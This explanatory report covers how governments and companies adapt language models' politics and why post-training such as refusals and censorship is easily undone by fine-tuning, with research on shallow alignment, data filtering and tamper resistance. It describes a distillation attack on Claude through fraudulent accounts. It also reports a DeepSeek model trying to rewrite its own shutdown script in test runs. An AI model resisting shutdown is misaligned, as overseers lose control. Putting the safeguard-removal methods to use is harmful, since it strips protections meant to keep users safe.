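OpenAI could almost certainly do this, since Graham and colleagues easily shifted the politics of its GPT-4.1. Keeping the change narrow would be harder, because the slant in that experiment spread to other subjects. A ChatGPT trained to speak well of one monarchy might likewise become more deferential to other governments. A tester could check for this by asking the Emirati and ordinary versions matching questions about the UAE and about other monarchies.

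Ordinary users in the UAE will keep the global ChatGPT. OpenAI plans to adapt it where Emirati law prohibits certain content and to tell users when a restriction applies. Albergotti does not say whether the restrictions would come from training or from a filter, or whether the government's own version would show such notices.

### American rules for models the government buys

The United States has also set political conditions for AI models, though only for those its federal agencies buy. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should not favour ideological dogmas, of which the order's main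 example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

The order requires agencies to include these principles in their contracts. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor violated the principles, the vendor pays the cost of shutting the system down. The order does not regulate models sold to the public, and unlike China's assessment, it sets no question bank or pass mark. A vendor can show that it complies by disclosing material such as the model's system prompt or evaluations, without handing over the weights.

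A developer could therefore comply with the order by rewriting those instructions. No developer seems to have announced that it retrained a model to comply, but this is only weak evidence that none did, because developers adjust how their models handle politics in ordinary post-training. An outsider who noticed a shift could not tell whether the order had caused it. Rozado's tests placed most chat models left of centre, so a developer that wanted to please the administration would have had something to change.

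The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* argues that both China and the US are trying to control what their models say at home and to spread their worldviews abroad. The comparison is fair about motives, but the American rule restricts only the models that developers sell to the government. The rule's weakness is that it names only one side's ideas as dogma, so an agency that followed its example closely would check for only one kind of bias.

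### Apple and Alibaba in China

Reports on Apple's plans for China have described both a filter and a change to the model. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple would use his company's AI in iPhones sold in China. Most of what is known about Alibaba's exact role at that time comes from Bloomberg, whose reporter Mark Gurman described a filter. Neowin's *Apple Intelligence in China to get a taste of censorship, says report* quotes him calling Alibaba "the censorship layer for China, per local laws, on top of Apple's own models". According to BGR, the models running on the phone would be the same as in the rest of the world.

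heise online's *Apple Intelligence in China* summarises Bloomberg's reporting differently, as a system that can analyse Apple's models and also "change" them. If that meant changing weights, Apple would have let Alibaba retrain its models. heise online then describes automatic filtering of the output, so "change" may refer only to the answers. Neowin also reported that the Chinese government would be able to request changes through Alibaba whenever it wanted to restrict what users see.

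By August 2026, reports had shifted towards Apple training a large language model specifically for China with Alibaba's support. Three unnamed people told Reuters about the model, according to The Standard's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*. Neither company responded to Reuters, which could not establish what role the model would play alongside Qwen.

China's technical standards could plausibly explain the shift. They require a local keyword check for on-device models, which could be the "layer" in the earlier reports. But they also set a 90% minimum for a model's raw output, which a filter cannot help it meet. A model trained for the American market might fail on questions about Taiwan or the Communist Party, and Apple would then have had to retrain it or build another. Nobody at Apple has confirmed this explanation.

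Apple at first seemed unlikely to be able to use a foreign model in China. A senior official at the CAC, China's internet regulator, said foreign device makers would have a "simple and straightforward approval process" if they used already-approved Chinese models, according to Apple World Today. Companies without a local partner faced a long and difficult process. The CAC still registered Apple's service in July 2026, about 22 months after Apple Intelligence launched elsewhere, according to The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China*. Reuters described Apple as the first foreign company with Beijing's approval to offer its own model in China. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then approved Qwen for Apple's devices, according to Engadget's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*, published in October.

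Apple and Alibaba announced the product on 31 October. According to Global Times' *Alibaba, Apple partner to bring Qwen to Apple Intelligence* (2026), Apple's own models handle tasks such as translating, summarising and rewriting text, while Qwen answers broader questions in Siri and writes new text. Users have to switch Qwen on, and Apple asks for consent before sending it a question or document. Neither company's announcement mentions content rules. The Russian site iXBT's *Apple встроит китайскую модель Qwen в Siri и другие функции Apple Intelligence* (2026) ("Apple will build the Chinese model Qwen into Siri and other Apple Intelligence functions") adds that Apple and Alibaba gave the Chinese authorities a way to check model updates. It names no source, so the claim needs confirmation. If it is correct, the authorities could object to updates that made the model more open.

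Developers in China received the first test version on 4 November. The early reactions in Global Times' *Apple rolls out beta update with Apple Intelligence for Chinese mainland market* concern network errors, battery use and Siri's tendency to return Baidu search results instead of its own answers, and none concerns political subjects. Apple sent out a third test version on 1 December, with the public release due that month, according to Sina's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026) ("iOS 27.3 Beta 3 released, with the final version arriving this month").

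The parts of this product would need to be tested separately. A question about Tiananmen might go to Qwen, to a Baidu search or nowhere, and an official answer from Qwen would not be evidence about Apple's model. A tester could reach Apple's model by asking a Chinese iPhone and a foreign one to summarise or rewrite the same article about Tiananmen. In tests by Naseh and colleagues, even R1 did such tasks without censorship, so if the Chinese phone refused, the cause would more likely be a filter than training. If both phones complied, Apple's model might still have been trained to give official answers to direct questions, which users would seldom ask through its announced functions.

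### Claude as a source of censored training data

A Western model can also help to censor a Chinese one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its model Claude for training. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and reported that in some of them DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive queries, such as questions about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism.

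Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted this text to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. This is an inference, because Anthropic can see requests to Claude but not what DeepSeek did with the replies. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific researchers through data attached to the requests, but it has not published the prompts. It also had an interest in the story, because it used the case to argue for American controls on chip exports.

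The inference is still reasonable, because a Chinese developer can't rely on refusals to pass the state's assessment and needs fluent replies that the censors will accept. Anthropic does not say how many of the exchanges were political. If only 1% were, that would be 1,500 examples, 50 times the number of scripted answers that made Qwen censor almost every Taiwan question in the experiment by Naseh and colleagues.

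The case shows that a model can generate training data with a different political slant from its own, but it is not evidence about rewriting a Western model, because no one changed Claude. Microsoft did the opposite when it used R1, a censored model, to help write the uncensored answers for MAI-DS-R1. Requests like those made to Claude are hard to block because each one may look harmless. A person might ask for a politer version of a question about a party leader for many reasons, and Anthropic says it recognises such campaigns mainly by their volume and repetition.

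### Language, law and political line

Supporters of local adaptation can point to the Taiwanese chatbot. The correct answer to a question like "When is National Day?" depends on which country the user lives in, and a model trained mostly on another country's text will often answer for the wrong one. Academia Sinica's president concluded that data in traditional Chinese is important in its own right and promised an audit mechanism for future projects.

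Taiwan's democratic government also funded an effort to stop an American model from sounding mainland Chinese, with the same kind of training a censor would use. Yang reports in *NSTC releases new AI language model* that the National Science and Technology Council built its TAIDE models on Llama and described them as carrying Taiwanese cultural values. Government slides on TAIDE list training for traditional Chinese, Taiwanese vocabulary, local knowledge, culture and values.

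The legal argument is that companies must obey the law wherever they operate. Albergotti points out that Facebook, Google and Apple have censored material for years to stay in some markets. The alternative may be a local product with stricter limits, or no product at all. An unnamed chief executive of a political advisory firm told Computer Weekly that the UAE's current speech restrictions would also apply to OpenAI's models there. The executive did not criticise the country for this, saying it is safe and well run and aims to make its citizens richer, not to be a democracy.

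The objection is that a ruling family's political line is neither a language nor a culture. Computer Weekly cites Freedom House, which ranks the UAE among the worst countries for political rights, and Human Rights Watch, which reports that the country has jailed scores of people under laws it uses to silence critics. A model that takes the monarchy's side would also help silence them, and because citizens who disagree risk prison, there is no way to know whether the monarchy's line reflects citizens' values. This is also awkward for OpenAI, which presented its UAE data centre project as a way to spread AI that upholds democracy and free expression.

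The objection is much stronger against some adaptations than others. Teaching ChatGPT an Emirati dialect doesn't threaten anyone's speech. A notice that the law forbids an answer restricts users without misleading them. Training a model to present the government's position as its own misleads users, and those who have no other version to compare it with may never notice.

Albergotti expects AI models to be harder for governments to control than social media, partly because open models are becoming small enough to run on phones. Dissidents could fine-tune such a model to produce criticism of their rulers and share copies. A state that has ChatGPT or Apple's assistant adapted to its rules would have no control over those copies, though it could still punish the people who carry them.

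## Why late training is easy to overwrite and what lasts longer

Dissidents could retrain an open model against their government because a little further training often undoes what a developer taught the model last. Researchers have proposed several explanations, mostly from work on safety training, such as teaching a model to refuse requests for weapons. Their experiments used harmful requests rather than political questions, so applying the explanations to censorship is an inference. The explanations lead to different predictions about which parts of the censorship will be easy to remove, and results from Chinese models fit some better than others.

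### Refusals in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. They gave 330 harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

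These openings account for much of the reduction in harmful answers. Without safety training, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and Gemma's base model to 85.4%. When the researchers made the base models begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Base models have learned from ordinary text that people who start by apologising rarely go on to comply. Safety training can therefore succeed by making such an opening likely and changing little else.

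To check whether developers' training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model one token at a time, using a measure called KL divergence:

*D*(*k*) = Σ *P*chat(*w*) × ln(*P*chat(*w*) / *P*base(*w*))

The sum runs over every token *w* that could come at position *k* in the reply. If the two models assign the same probabilities, *D* is zero. On harmful answers, *D* was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. After the opening, the chat model continues the reply much as the base model would.

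Qi and colleagues blame the way developers train models. People who write example replies don't write ones that start explaining how to commit a burglary and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for its own replies, and if these nearly always open with a refusal, it is rarely penalized for what it would write after a different opening. This would also explain why the training is so easy to undo. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on a small set of harmful examples, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six weight updates. The fine-tuning changed the probabilities of the first few tokens most.

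R1's censorship fits this explanation well in one respect. R1 usually skips its reasoning on sensitive questions, so the first characters of its output largely determine the rest. When Naseh and colleagues made it reason, it answered nearly all of these questions. Its scripted answers fit less well because they run to a paragraph or more. But a model may need little training to finish a script once it has started, since Chinese state media contain many similar paragraphs, which it probably saw in pre-training.

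If the explanation is right, brief training should remove refusals and stock scripts more easily than official framing that has no fixed opening, like the fluent propaganda Frank found in Qwen3.5. A researcher could test this by computing *D*(*k*) for a Chinese base model and its chat version on political questions. If the censorship is only in the opening, *D* should fall close to zero after the first sentence. ("Deep" here refers to the position in the reply. Frank's result that interventions worked best around the middle of the network concerns its layers, so the two findings don't conflict.)

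Developers can probably make such training affect later parts of the reply. Qi and colleagues added examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, which often made models harder to trick. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a larger effect from a staged training method. On 200 unsafe replies, it suppressed the unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. A Chinese developer could presumably train political answers the same way, which would make the censorship harder to get around with a prompt. The result doesn't show that such training would survive someone else's fine-tuning.

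### The pull of the larger data set

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that late training is easy to overwrite because it uses less data than earlier training. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in few bits. Because a model has limited capacity, it compresses best overall by giving priority to its largest data set. When the model is then trained on something new, its compression of the smaller data sets worsens most.

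Their relation between the size of a data set and its resistance to change has the same form as the law for two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less:

|*D*pre| × Δpre ≈ |*D*post| × Δpost

Here |*D*pre| and |*D*post| are the amounts of pre-training and post-training data. Δpre and Δpost are how far some further training moves the model away from each of them, measured as a change in KL divergence. Dividing gives

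Δpost / Δpre ≈ |*D*pre| / |*D*post|.

Suppose a developer pre-trained a model on 10 trillion tokens and post-trained it on 100 million, a ratio of 100,000 to 1. If a company's fine-tuning then moves the model 0.00001 away from the pre-training data, it moves the model about 1 away from the post-training data. A change of 1 means that each token of the developer's preferred answers has become roughly 2.7 times less likely on average. The model's general command of language would be almost untouched, but the answers its developer taught it last would change a great deal. R1-1776 showed this pattern. Its political answers changed almost completely, while its English benchmark scores barely moved.

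The relation holds only up to a constant factor, so it is only good for order-of-magnitude estimates. It applies only when the new data is much smaller than the post-training data. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the text, an assumption that Ji and colleagues call the main limitation of their theory. The derivation treats the model as if it had learned all the data sets together, but in practice the new data comes last and may count for more than its size suggests.

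They also ran two kinds of experiment. In the first, they fine-tuned three Llama base models, saved copies at three stages and collected each copy's replies to new prompts. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' replies, and vice versa. Training later copies on earlier copies' replies gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, though the gap was sometimes tiny (0.2320 against 0.2327 in one case).

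For the second, they trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe examples started out safer but got worse faster, and ended up less safe than the others. In similar tests on three sizes of Qwen and on versions of TinyLlama with different amounts of pre-training, the effect grew with model size and pre-training. If this carries over to political censorship, a developer can't make it last just by adding more examples in post-training.

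The theory's prediction for a Chinese model depends on the model's pre-training text. If that text contains accurate accounts of 1989, decensoring moves the model back towards something it already learned. In Chinese, the same tendency to return to pre-training could lead back to the official line, because state media supply much of the text. Recensoring a Western model would usually move it away from its pre-training, so the new line should wear off when somebody later retrains the model for another purpose. The four Japanese derivatives of Qwen are mixed evidence on whether retraining has this effect, because two lost most of their political character and two kept some of it.

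The Taiwan experiment needed only 30 examples to add censorship. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the experiment measured how fast the censorship took hold, not how long it would last.

The theory also fits the return of refusals in the quantized copy of Perplexity's 70-billion-parameter model. It predicts that a disturbance will weaken the effect of the smaller data set most, and that data set was probably Perplexity's. However, quantization rounds the weights rather than training them on new data, so this is only an analogy.

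Ji and colleagues' relation could also explain why the hobbyist's training data worked on Qwen3.6 and largely failed on Qwen3.8. If Alibaba taught Qwen3.8 the political line with more data or at an earlier stage, the line would be harder to overwrite. Conmy suspected that Alibaba had trained a Qwen3.5 base model further before releasing it, which makes this possible, but nobody outside the company knows.

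### Knowledge the model never learned

In both explanations, a tendency returns because something older is still in the weights. Jain and colleagues (2023) argued that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without removing them. A small amount of further training can therefore bring back knowledge that a model seemed to have lost. If the model never had the knowledge, whoever retrains it has to supply it.

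The best evidence on this concerns hazardous biology, not politics. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dangerous subjects before pre-training and then tested how hard it was to put the knowledge back. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of warning words, which came to about 8% of the pre-training documents. One version discarded every flagged document. A milder version used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last stage of pre-training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

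The test was a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The researchers found that a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and ran a second version in which the model judged each answer separately. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not fall noticeably.

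O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the best protections added in post-training withstood. The 300 million tokens are nearly six times as many as Nous used to change Qwen's politics, but the models and aims differ too much for a close comparison.

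The researchers concede that this isn't much in absolute terms, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data, since the biology data set and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. Good data on politics is much easier to get. Encyclopedias have reliable accounts of the Tiananmen crackdown, so a model that had never read about it would be cheap to teach. Details about lesser-known dissidents would take more work.

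Filtering would also work poorly for a censor, because a public chatbot in China can't refuse most political questions, and a model with no information about a subject tends to produce made-up answers. R1 and GLM-Z1-9B contain far more information about censored subjects than they normally output, so their developers evidently did not filter these subjects thoroughly. However, censorship of the Chinese internet may have removed some facts before any developer collected the text.

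O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach models false information by adding biology documents rewritten to contain errors. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. They suspect that their documents were too inconsistent to give the models a coherent false belief. State media repeat one consistent story, so this failure is weak evidence that propaganda in pre-training data would fail too. The results of Waight and colleagues suggest that such propaganda does have an effect.

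A filtered model can still use facts in its prompt. When the researchers included a passage with the answer, the filtered models answered about as well as an ordinary one. A filtered chatbot that searches the web would likewise be able to answer questions about a banned event unless the search results left it out.

Filtering seems to work much less well on tendencies than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that models other researchers had pre-trained on data with toxic text removed did not consistently resist later fine-tuning any better. They suggest that a tendency, such as being rude or following a set of principles, doesn't depend on precise knowledge from a small number of documents, so there is no particular text to remove. Siding with a government is such a tendency. If they are right, a censor could use filtering to keep a model ignorant of an event for a while, but not to keep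 it siding with the government. A Western developer who wanted a model to stay politically open after release would have the same difficulty.

### Making open weights resist change

Researchers have tried for several years to build models that keep their safety training when others modify them. Their methods have usually looked better in the original papers than in later tests. According to O'Brien and colleagues, as of 2025 further training could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps, and often within a few dozen. They note that two later studies found that one prominent method struggled against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent.

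The researchers also tested circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing of harmful text becomes scrambled. Against ordinary questions, it protected the model about as well as filtering did. But it soon failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore remove this kind of protection by accident. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected the model better than either method alone, but the combination still failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied it with the missing information.

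As O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, such tests show only the least that a determined person could do, because someone may later find a better method. A developer must choose its defences before release, but people who have the weights can keep trying to remove them. The newest models have fared no better than the research ones, as the quick removal of Qwen3.8-27B's refusals showed. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, from May 2026, reports more resistance to attacks that manipulate the opening of a reply, but this is less useful against someone who can change the weights.

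Ji and colleagues thought in 2024 that cleaning the pre-training data would work but cost too much. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* needed little computing power, which weakens that objection, at least for a single well-defined subject. China's national standard instead suggests "safety fine-tuning", the type of training that has been easiest to undo. A model can pass the Chinese assessment at release and still be easy for a foreign company to decensor.

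### What a developer can still control

A developer keeps the most control by not publishing the weights. Companies that run their own models can monitor users, ban them and correct the model at any time. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, written after DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, calls such safeguards "trivial to remove" from open-weight models and adds that a release cannot be reversed. For example, the original page for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared after people discovered that the model could produce child sexual abuse material, but the model still circulates.

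A closed-weight model's politics can still change if the developer lets customers fine-tune it, as OpenAI does. A developer can keep more control by training a customer's version itself, as OpenAI is reportedly doing for the UAE, because it then chooses the data, tests the result and can refuse requests. It can also limit how far the training may go. Qi and colleagues made safety training more durable with a training objective that penalises large changes to the first tokens of a reply. This helps only when the developer runs the training, because someone with the weights can leave the penalty out. Competitors can still train their own models on a closed model's answers.

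DeepSeek normally publishes its models' weights, but it has set conditions for holding back particular models. It published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model on its own servers and whether to release the weights. It compares each model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones in four areas, and assigns the model a level in each. The areas are cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

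| Level | Capability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | standard procedure |
| L2 | at or above the strongest open-weight model, below the leading closed ones | analysis against DeepSeek's "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, tests without filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | at or above the leading closed models | only if the analysis documents a margin of safety below the red lines |

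凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* ("DeepSeek discloses its AI systemic risk policy and sets red lines for open release", 2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may delay the release, publish a different version or remove the dangerous ability. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* ("Chinese AI may block downloads of its most advanced technologies", 2026) notes that the policy doesn't close any particular model. Still, the tone has changed since July, when DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company would open even its strongest models. That quotation is second-hand, from Russian accounts cited in АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой* ("DeepSeek has changed its mind about being open").

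The tests without filters are useful because filters can change the results considerably. About a week before the policy came out, the AI safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of test runs without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the unfiltered tests are meant to reflect how outsiders could run a downloaded model. But removing the filters on DeepSeek's servers doesn't change the model's weights. A model that refuses a dangerous request in this test might comply after someone else fine-tunes it, so a realistic test would have to include retrained copies, which neither account mentions.

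The thresholds also depend on how capable competing models are. If another company publishes a stronger open model, a DeepSeek model at L2 can fall to L1, and the extra conditions no longer apply. This is reasonable if the question is how much danger one more release adds, but it means DeepSeek's caution depends partly on what its rivals publish. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and has not promised to publish its full safety analysis for the most capable models, so outsiders may be unable to check a decision to release one.

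Political content is not one of the four risk areas, so a model's stance on Taiwan should not affect whether DeepSeek publishes it. The policy is meant to stop misuse, but it could also protect censorship. If DeepSeek withheld the weights of an L3 model, foreign companies could use it only through DeepSeek's servers and could not retrain it as Perplexity and Microsoft retrained R1. The policy would not affect R1 or any other model whose weights people have already downloaded.
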